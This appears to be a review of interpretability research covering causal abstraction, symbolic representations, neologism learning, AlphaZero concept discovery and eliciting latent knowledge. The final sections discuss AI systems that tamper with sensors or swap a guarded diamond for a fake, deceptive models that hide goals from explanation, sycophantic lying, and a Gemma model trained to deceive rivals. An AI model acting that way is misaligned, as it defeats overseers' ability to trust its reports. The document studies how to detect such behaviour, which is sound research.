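Work by Méloux and colleagues, cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), shows that many algorithms can match the same network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each of the program's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable in the program and one for the rest.

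A program that matches a network perfectly can also be useless as an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. A program helps people only if it is simpler than the network it describes.

### When the mapping does the work

The most serious objection to causal abstraction is that its definition allows mappings between the network and the program that are much more complicated than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if researchers may use any mapping, they can match any network to any program. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations exist for every possible output.

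The rough reason is that if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can determine the input from them and calculate S itself. After the swap, it can set the activations to whatever values make the network output 12. The mapping then does the addition, and the network may be unable to add at all.

The researchers confirmed the problem in experiments where a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Language models with random weights couldn't do this task, but with nonlinear mappings they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The researchers could also match the smallest trained models in the study to a program for the task, even though those models couldn't do it.

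One reply is to allow only linear mappings, so that the proof no longer applies. This restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store their variables linearly, and a search limited to linear mappings could miss variables stored in other ways. Another reply is to take the complexity of the mapping into account. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity needed reflects something about the network. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one would therefore make the results more informative. But there is no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

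Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra activation that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but that no later part of the model uses. Another direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

In a toy version, the extra activation is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the model outputs "are" when a second activation is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). If a researcher swaps the value along the direction (1, 1) from the woman's sentence into the man's, the result is (0, 1), and the model outputs "are". The model doesn't use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, but the swap makes it look as if it does because the direction (1, 1) combines the two activations.

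Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search found such features using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Running the toy model unaltered would expose the flaw, because it outputs "is" for both sentences. A program with the right outputs but the wrong intermediate steps would be harder to detect. Researchers can also swap the components of a direction separately. In the example, swapping only the gender activation doesn't change the verb. But in a real network, nobody knows in advance what the components are.

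Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can succeed by using a normally dormant direction, and Wu and colleagues replied that this isn't inherently a problem. Their reply seems less persuasive for parasite features. The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, but the model never uses gender to control it.

### Symbolic structure in vectors

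McCoy and colleagues proposed that networks combine the vector for each item, called a filler, with a vector for its role. Fillers needn't be words. In the list Q, M, Z, the letter M is a filler and "second" is its role. The researchers claim that networks develop this symbolic structure even though nobody built it in. To test the claim, they express it as a formula and check whether a network still works when its representations are replaced with ones computed from the formula.

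The formula is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is the vector for a filler and each r is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication in the earlier example of cats chasing dogs. W and b then convert the sum into the network's own coordinates.

In their method, DISCOVER, the researchers first choose which roles to try, such as a letter's position counted from the left. They then train the vectors, W and b to make E as close as possible to the network's real activations. Finally, they feed E into the rest of the network and count how often the whole output is still correct.

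They began with four types of small network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role combined its positions from the left and from the right, the formula gave an average accuracy of at least 97.3% for every type and task. It worked poorly when all letters had the same role.

DISCOVER also learns a mapping, so it could face the same objection as causal abstraction, but its formula is too restricted to fit everything. A version that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than the version based on positions, which had 21.

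McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the words of a list or sentence from a model's activations at the full stop that followed. The formula could replace the activations with little or no loss of accuracy when the roles were suitable. But this doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure, because it was the separate network that reconstructed the words.

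A stronger test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. The researchers replaced the model's representations of each problem at every layer and let the model produce the answer itself. With roles designed for each task, the model's average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

They then edited parts of the representations. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. This kind of edit worked 97.8% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

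A network could also pass these tests by storing a separate vector for every combination, such as "C in third place". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some of the combinations, then tested it on those. If the network had no system for combining letters and positions, no method could do better than guessing where the unfamiliar letters go. When there are three unfamiliar letters, a guess is right one time in six. The formula did clearly better than guessing for nearly all the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

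These results are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses these representations, and of what they contain, but McCoy and colleagues don't explain how the network builds the vectors or how later layers process them. The formula's success shows that it includes the information the network needs, but it may also make distinctions that the network doesn't. People also have to guess the roles in advance, which is easier for a list of letters than for an ordinary conversation.

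### Are human-style programs the right description?

Cognitive scientists have argued for decades about whether symbolic descriptions suit neural networks. Eliminativists think such descriptions are sometimes useful but often misleading, and that theories should describe the network's own computation. Implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only by running one internally. McCoy and colleagues favour an intermediate position, limitivism, which holds that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them.

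McCoy and colleagues' most interesting evidence for limitivism comes from complicated sentences. Although the separate network was trained only on GPT-OSS's real activations, it reconstructed more of these sentences correctly from the formula's imitation of one layer's activations (96%) than from the real ones (71%). McCoy and colleagues conclude that the symbolic structure is present in the activations but noisy, and that the formula gives a clean version of it. An eliminativist could reply that the formula must leave out something in the real activations, since the network does better without them.

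In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) gives another reason to doubt that networks contain tidy programs. He argues that networks often track real regularities, but often with variables that don't match the natural variables of the subject. Their competence also tends to be spread over many fragments, each reliable in its own area. He calls this the fractured understanding hypothesis.

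Part of his reasoning is mathematical. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so they compute functions made of flat pieces joined together. Suppose such a network learns to square numbers by joining the correct answers at 0, 1, 2 and 3 with straight lines. For 2.5 it gives 6.5, close to the true value of 6.25. For 10 it extends the last line and gives 44 instead of 100. "It squares its input" therefore describes the network well between 0 and 3 but badly at 10.

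Researchers disagree partly about whether they find structure in a network or impose it. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) judged that three of five influential papers treated representations as constructions, and that none treated them as structures that exist independently in nature. This sample of five papers, classified by one person, only illustrates the range of views.

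The disagreement is partly testable. A program that keeps predicting the effects of swaps on new kinds of input is hard to dismiss as something people have imposed, but one that works only on the inputs used to find it would give the eliminativists some support. McCoy and colleagues' tests are somewhat biased toward symbolic descriptions, because a simple program could perform all their tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most uses of language.

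The reason the program sometimes fails also matters. McCoy and colleagues suspect that some edits to GPT-OSS failed because networks gain something by departing from exact symbols, such as the ability to combine strict rules with loose statistical patterns. They consider noise a possible but less likely explanation. If they are right, a human-style program would leave out part of what makes the network capable, and people might need new words to describe that part.

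## What if a model has a concept that people lack?

Most methods for connecting networks to human concepts start from words people already have. Training a probe requires examples of a known concept, and developers can repair an incomplete concept bottleneck only if they know what is missing. These methods are less useful when a model relies on an idea that nobody has had.

A possible case comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won that game. It may have recognised a general pattern that made the move strong, but if so, people still don't know what the pattern was.

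### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues think that people will need new words to understand such systems. Their argument has three steps:

1. People and machines have different concepts.
2. Understanding and controlling machines is therefore a problem of communication between the two.
3. People and machines can't communicate well about unfamiliar concepts without new words, or neologisms.

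They assume the first step without arguing for it, and they expect even concepts that seem shared to differ. Comparisons of models with people support a modest version of that expectation, since language models match human categories much better than they match human ratings of typicality.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the differences to grow rather than disappear as models improve, because a machine that surpasses people must be doing something that people don't know how to do. But that needn't involve a new concept. A program that wins by checking millions of moves, for example, may have no concept that its human opponent lacks. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) list three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that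 people don't have.

The second step is reasonable for getting a model to do what people want, but less so for learning how the model works. People can control a model with a word that reliably produces short answers and still not know how the model shortens them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that neologisms don't solve whether an explanation is faithful. They count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful.

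They also argue against mapping a network's circuits completely. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a tiny worm, but the map alone hasn't given them a meaningful understanding of the animal. This is a good reason not to rely on complete maps, but researchers have other options. The readable programs they test with causal abstraction are much simpler than a full map and explain more than a single word.

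### Do existing words suffice?

People often learn something new without inventing a word for it, by combining existing words into a longer description. They probably couldn't understand an idea that they couldn't describe at all.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but they argue that the description could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". Chess players use "fork" for a move that attacks two pieces at once. Anyone can understand the definition, but the name makes it much easier to discuss how to set up a fork or avoid one.

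This reply shows that new words are convenient, perhaps very convenient. That is a weaker conclusion than the title of their paper, which claims that people can't understand AI with existing vocabulary. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, lists two beliefs behind it. One is that existing human languages are not good enough for the task. The other is that new words let researchers use a model's own command of language to investigate and control it. The second could be true even if the first is false.

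New words may also protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment even in cases nobody has checked. Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept in ways they haven't yet discovered.

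However, people can't learn what a label refers to from the label alone. Hewitt and colleagues say that a useful new concept must be close enough to what people already know that they can learn it with help. They borrow this requirement from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the range of such concepts the zone of proximal development.

### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. Unlike the researchers who had probed its network for human concepts, they had no labelled examples, so they used AlphaZero's own choices.

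AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores where the moves lead. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates as worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that the network represents this concept as a direction. They looked for the vector v that

minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + …

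while satisfying v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the same list for a worse line. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one. When AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Minimising the sum favours vectors with few nonzero entries, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge without irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

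Suppose a layer has three activations and each line of play has two steps:

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The inequality alone would allow v = (0, 0, 0), so in this example the preferred line must score higher by at least 1 at each step. The vector (0.8, 0.4, 0) meets this requirement, with differences of 1 and 1.2, and its entries add up to 1.2. The vector (1, 0, 0) also meets it, with differences of 1 and 2, and its entries add up to 1. Every other vector that meets the requirement has a larger sum, so (1, 0, 0) is the solution.

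Two lines of play can differ in many ways, so Schut and colleagues added comparisons with worse lines that branch off from the preferred line one or more moves later. Each comparison adds constraints, which makes v less likely to reflect noise or mix several concepts.

### Keeping the concepts that are new and teachable

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. AlphaZero's games had the higher rank in two of the late layers. The raw descriptions of its boards had a lower rank than those from the human games, so more varied positions don't explain the difference.

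They also used these two sets of games to test whether a concept was new. Suppose a layer has three activations, and only the first two vary across the human games, while all three vary across AlphaZero's games. A concept with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) would count as new, because its third entry isn't zero and so no combination of directions from the human games could produce it. The test shows that the concept adds something missing from the sampled grandmaster games, but some player may still have thought of it.

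The other test was whether the concept could be taught. The researchers found positions that exemplified each concept and used them to train another AI system that lacked it. They kept the concept if this system improved faster at playing such positions. A random vector should produce no such improvement.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but according to the researchers it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

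### Teaching four grandmasters

In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves, and the researchers tested them again. Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters were better at finding moves that matched AlphaZero's afterwards. The players' comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

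If even one of the four grandmasters really learned a concept that no human player had, then people can learn from what a network represents internally. But all four were world champions, so we can't tell from their results how well the method would work for ordinary players.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because the grandmasters might have improved for other reasons. They had more practice by the second test, and they may have learned that the answer to this kind of puzzle is usually a move that looks wrong. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. If its members had improved as much, the particular concepts would have made no difference.

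Luck can also change an individual score considerably. Suppose a player has a one in three chance of finding AlphaZero's move in any position, sees 12 positions before the lesson and 12 after it, and learns nothing. About a quarter of the time, the player will still find AlphaZero's move in at least two more positions after the lesson than before it. The scores also measure only agreement with AlphaZero, so they don't show whether the grandmasters would win more games.

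The study gives some support to the first step of the argument for new words, that machines have concepts people lack, but less to the third step. Schut and colleagues think other subjects may require new language, but they did without it here because chess champions are good at picking up patterns from examples. They also say the discovered concepts often combine known chess concepts in ways that break with traditional principles. This fits the view that people can describe an unfamiliar idea by combining words they already have.

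### Teaching a model a new word

People can exchange concepts with a language model more directly, because it already uses words. Neologism learning adds one new token to the model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, the vector that represents it. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues first tried the method with three words. One helped Gemma, a small Google model, write answers of a specified length. Another made its answers more varied. Without this word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked repeatedly to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having named a randomly chosen number. Random guessing gives a 69% chance after ten guesses, and the new word brought Gemma much closer to that.

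The third word stood for Gemma's own concept of a good answer. The researchers trained it on answers that Gemma had rated highly and answers it had rated poorly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, the answer was effusive. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good", Gemma refused to give a recipe. On average, Gemma rated the "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" answers 3.2.

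A later, larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and single-sentence answers. The researchers started each new word's embedding from that of an unrelated word, then added a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions. Each question came with a chosen answer that showed the concept and a rejected answer that didn't.

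The training loss has two parts:

L = −ln σ(β(r_chosen − r_rejected)) − ln σ(β r_chosen)

Here r is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began, σ(t) is 1/(1 + e^−t), and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in r. The first part falls when the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This can happen even if both answers become less probable, which the second part discourages. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.83 if r is 2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one.

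To score each word, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples it closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma's answers were usually about 787 words long, and the training examples for short answers averaged 90. The new word for short answers closed 105% of this gap, bringing the average down to about 55 words. Across the seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The exception was the word for long answers, which closed only 36%.

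These concepts all have English names, so they don't test whether a neologism can capture an idea that people lack. One experiment came closer by training a new word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no ready description of what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. But for short answers, the examples worked better than the new word, at 92% compared with 74%.

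*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) extends the approach from concepts to skills. Ordinary further training can add new abilities to a model but risks making it forget old ones, and the paper's method is meant to avoid that risk.

### Asking the model what the word means

When a neologism stands for a concept that only the model has, people can use the word to control the model without learning what it means. Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked Gemma to define the words it had learned. Gemma had been trained on examples of the behaviour each word stood for, but not on descriptions of it. It still defined the word for wrong answers as a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

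A model could easily make up such a definition, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. They call this plug-in evaluation. A good definition should change the model's behaviour in the same way as the new word does. To produce the longer definitions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about each word, and a Gemini model summarised the answers as an instruction. They also asked Gemma for synonyms and tested those one at a time.

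| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | By the longer definition | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer definitions did nearly as well as the words themselves, which is impressive for a model that had never seen the words defined. This also weakens the claim that people need new words, since a paragraph of ordinary English could usually replace one.

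But a definition can pass this test and still be wrong. The definition for wrong answers told the model to be either enthusiastic and confused or brief and unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. Random characters would count as a wrong answer, but so would a fluent answer that gives the wrong capital of France. The definition scored 127% because it produced even more wrongness than the training examples did, which doesn't mean it described them correctly.

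The definition for frequent use of "like" has a different flaw. The researchers suspect that Gemma used "like" often in its answers to the 12 questions and that Gemini detected this. If so, the definition is based partly on how Gemma wrote rather than on its description of the word.

### Synonyms that work only for machines

Some of the synonyms made little sense to people but still changed the model's behaviour. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

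The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. In a similar case, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering and closed 25% of the gap. Asking for a "tiny" answer closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers.

The word "lack" probably doesn't shorten the answers just because it is odd in this request, since among the other synonyms for single-sentence answers, "statement" closed 86% of the gap and "record" closed none of it. But "lack" isn't completely alien to people, who might also guess from the request that the answer should leave something out. Also, Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers would be.

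These synonyms show that a model's definitions of its own concepts can mislead people. A word can produce the right behaviour in the model but give the wrong idea to a person who reads it in its ordinary sense. For example, someone told that a concept means "unrivaled" would expect excellent answers rather than flattering ones.

### A follow-up with invented words

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B, a model from another developer. They trained one word for answers under 50 words and another, "kidmode", for answers suitable for schoolchildren. They also tried the plain English instructions that had produced the training examples.

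| Prompt | Average length in words | Suitability for children, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 303 | 3.0 |
| Plain-English instructions | 55 | 6.9 |
| The new word for that concept | 53 | 6.1 |
| Both new words together | 82 | 4.1 |
| Training examples | 41 | 7.5 |

Plain English worked as well as the new word for short answers and better for children's answers. One would expect this if existing words suffice, but the test favours plain English because both concepts are easy to describe. The combined prompt is more of a problem for neologisms, because combining well is supposed to be one of their main advantages. Hewitt and colleagues had found that their words combined fairly well, and better when training used several phrasings.

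When Park and colleagues prompted the model to describe "kidmode" answers, it occasionally produced made-up words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". The model's definition of "Poornessily" was making things simple and easy for everyone to understand.

Park and colleagues suggest that these invented words may have appeared because the model failed to produce "kidmode" itself, rather than because it had its own names for a concept. During training, "kidmode" had appeared only in questions. Hewitt and colleagues had prevented their model from producing the new words, so they wouldn't have seen this. Researchers could test the explanation by including the new word in some of the training answers and checking whether the model stops producing invented words.

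### Learning from the model in conversation

Unlike a definition, which is the same for every reader, teaching can be adapted to what a person already knows. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about itself in this way. In what the paper calls agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in a conversation of several turns, keeps track of what the person knows, and uses this to help them understand the model better.

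In one of their hypothetical examples, a language model with AlphaZero's skill at chess teaches a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres. The model coins a name for a superhuman concept, sets puzzles at the right difficulty and answers questions about them. The player would get explanations suited to their level, which the four grandmasters didn't get from looking at AlphaZero's moves.

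Kim and colleagues propose to measure how well a person has learned a model's concept by how accurately the person predicts the model's judgments. Suppose the concept is what the model considers a good answer. After the conversation, the person sees new questions and answers and predicts whether the model would approve of each answer. If 42 of 50 predictions are right, the score is 84%. A fair test would also compare this score with what someone could get without learning the concept. If the model approves of 80% of all answers, a person could score 80% by always predicting approval.

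Testing whether people can predict a model's outputs is stricter than asking them whether an explanation was helpful. If the explanation wrongly states that the model favors flowery language, people who rely on it should make less accurate predictions. This test would also have been useful for the neologism for what Gemma rates as a good answer, because the researchers measured Gemma's ratings but not whether people could predict them. When nobody can look up the correct verdict, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring success at a task, such as whether a chess player's rating improves.

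The method's main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that it depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could explain its harmless behaviour accurately and omit the rest. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking for hidden goals, they therefore recommend methods that inspect a model's internals. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers alter its internal variables. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with the effects of the changes. They haven't tested this, and it would help only if the researchers could already interpret those effects.

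Even an honest model may not be able to explain its behavior. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who can speak fluently but struggle to state the rules they follow. Kim and colleagues hope that a person's questions could help the person and the model work out an explanation together, though a model that can't explain its behavior might also give a plausible guess.

The method is also hard to evaluate. The person's replies shape what the model says next, so conversations differ, and researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate what made it work. Studies with people are also expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human students during development and keeping real people for the final test. Language models would be poor substitutes when testing machine-only synonyms, because they might already understand "lack".

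## How can a wrong translation be detected?

People can check the label "striped chest" by looking at the bird. But they most need a translation when a model represents something they can't observe, and then they have nothing to compare the translation with. A description may fit every case people can judge and still be wrong about the rest.

### Two translators for one vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people, then carries them out.

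Some actions only look good, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent this trick in some way. The developers therefore add a second output, called the reporter, that can use the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people know the answer.

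This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and uses nothing else from the predictor.

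| Is the diamond in the room? | Answer people would give | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber visibly carries it off | No | No | No |
| Someone clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | No |
| Someone swaps it for a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

Adding more cases like the first three wouldn't help, however many there were, because both reporters answer them correctly. Cases like the last would help only if they were labeled correctly, but people who watched the video would label the fake "yes", which would reward the human simulator.

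Ordinary labeling mistakes have the same effect. If people misjudge 10 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,990. If training produces the human simulator, the reporter offers no protection, because it gives a reassuring answer about any plan that would fool people.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy by looking for any plausible situation in which it would fail. This standard is demanding, since a remedy that isn't guaranteed to work might still work most of the time.

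One remedy is to let the person who plans the tampering write the labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera, and the planner exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. But training could instead produce a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would match the planner's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

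AI assistants might teach people that physics, but finding useful knowledge through training may take much less work than turning it into something people understand. For example, a network that explains why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the fold.

A more speculative proposal is to search for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the videos best. However, the best picture for prediction may not include diamonds. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an "ontology" is the set of things that a person or model takes the world to contain. People who adopted such a picture could predict the videos perfectly without knowing how to say whether the diamond was in the room.

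### Penalties for the wrong translator

Developers could also make training favour the direct translator, even though both reporters fit the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might do this.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a huge predictor, translation may be more complex than imitating a person |
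| Computation | The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Imitating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
| Using variables that the predictor computes late | The human simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what is true |
| Working with many predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | The human simulator can give nonsense answers for every other predictor |
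| Inconsistency between similar cases | The human simulator reports tampering only when people could notice it | A reporter may find a cheap way to look consistent |

For example, suppose a skilled robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the robber may not have taken it yet. A reporter under pressure to use only early variables could answer "yes" at this point.

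Christiano and colleagues consider some of these objections stronger than others. They leave open whether the direct translator could need less computation on a well-chosen set of training cases, and they describe their argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

Researchers could also tell the two reporters apart by changing the variables that place the diamond in the vault while leaving the predicted video alone. The direct translator's answer should change, and the human simulator's shouldn't. But researchers would need to know which variables represent the diamond, and that is the translation they are trying to check. They could identify the variables in easy cases, but they would have to trust that the same variables represent the diamond in hard ones.

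### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this argument. They define an answer y to a question about Y as honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′

Here P is the probability according to the model's beliefs, and o is what the model observes. An honest answer can be false. A model that assigns a 70% probability to rain is honest if it answers "rain", even if the day turns out dry.

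In this setting, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable model learns to give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, the model may still learn to imitate it.

The theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because training on feedback may still produce an honest model, though it isn't guaranteed to. The result for a perfect evaluator also applies only to training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable models, and the penalties in the table are attempts to make it do so. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model use the same variables, so the problem remains even without an ontology mismatch.

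### Reading the truth from activations

Researchers can look for the truth in a model's activations instead of relying on its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched without labels for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. If a probe gives "canaries are birds" a probability of 0.9, it should give "canaries are not birds" about 0.1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. However, the answers a person would give can be just as consistent, so consistency can't distinguish the two translators.

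Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In an addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65. The researchers trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success by

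share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, its AUC was 0.79. The floor there was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer.

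This result was encouraging, but the setting was favourable. The models had to represent the truth to answer for Alice, and the researchers knew the answers even to the hard questions.

Later results are more mixed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on other kinds, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

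A probe trained on all the kinds of lie did well on each, so the activations did contain the information. But training it requires labelled examples of every kind, and people may not have examples of the kind they most need to detect. Ying and colleagues also found that adding the most general truth direction to the activations made the model's answers slightly worse, while adding narrower directions improved them. The general direction may therefore be present in the activations without contributing to truthful answers.

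### When two probes pass the same test

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game that reproduces the vault problem on a small scale. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be measuring either.

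With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, probes trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer. Probes trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000, so the low score did not mean that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

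In another model, two probes classified new ally cases perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. Perfect accuracy on the cases people trust therefore could not be used to predict which probe would fail on the others.

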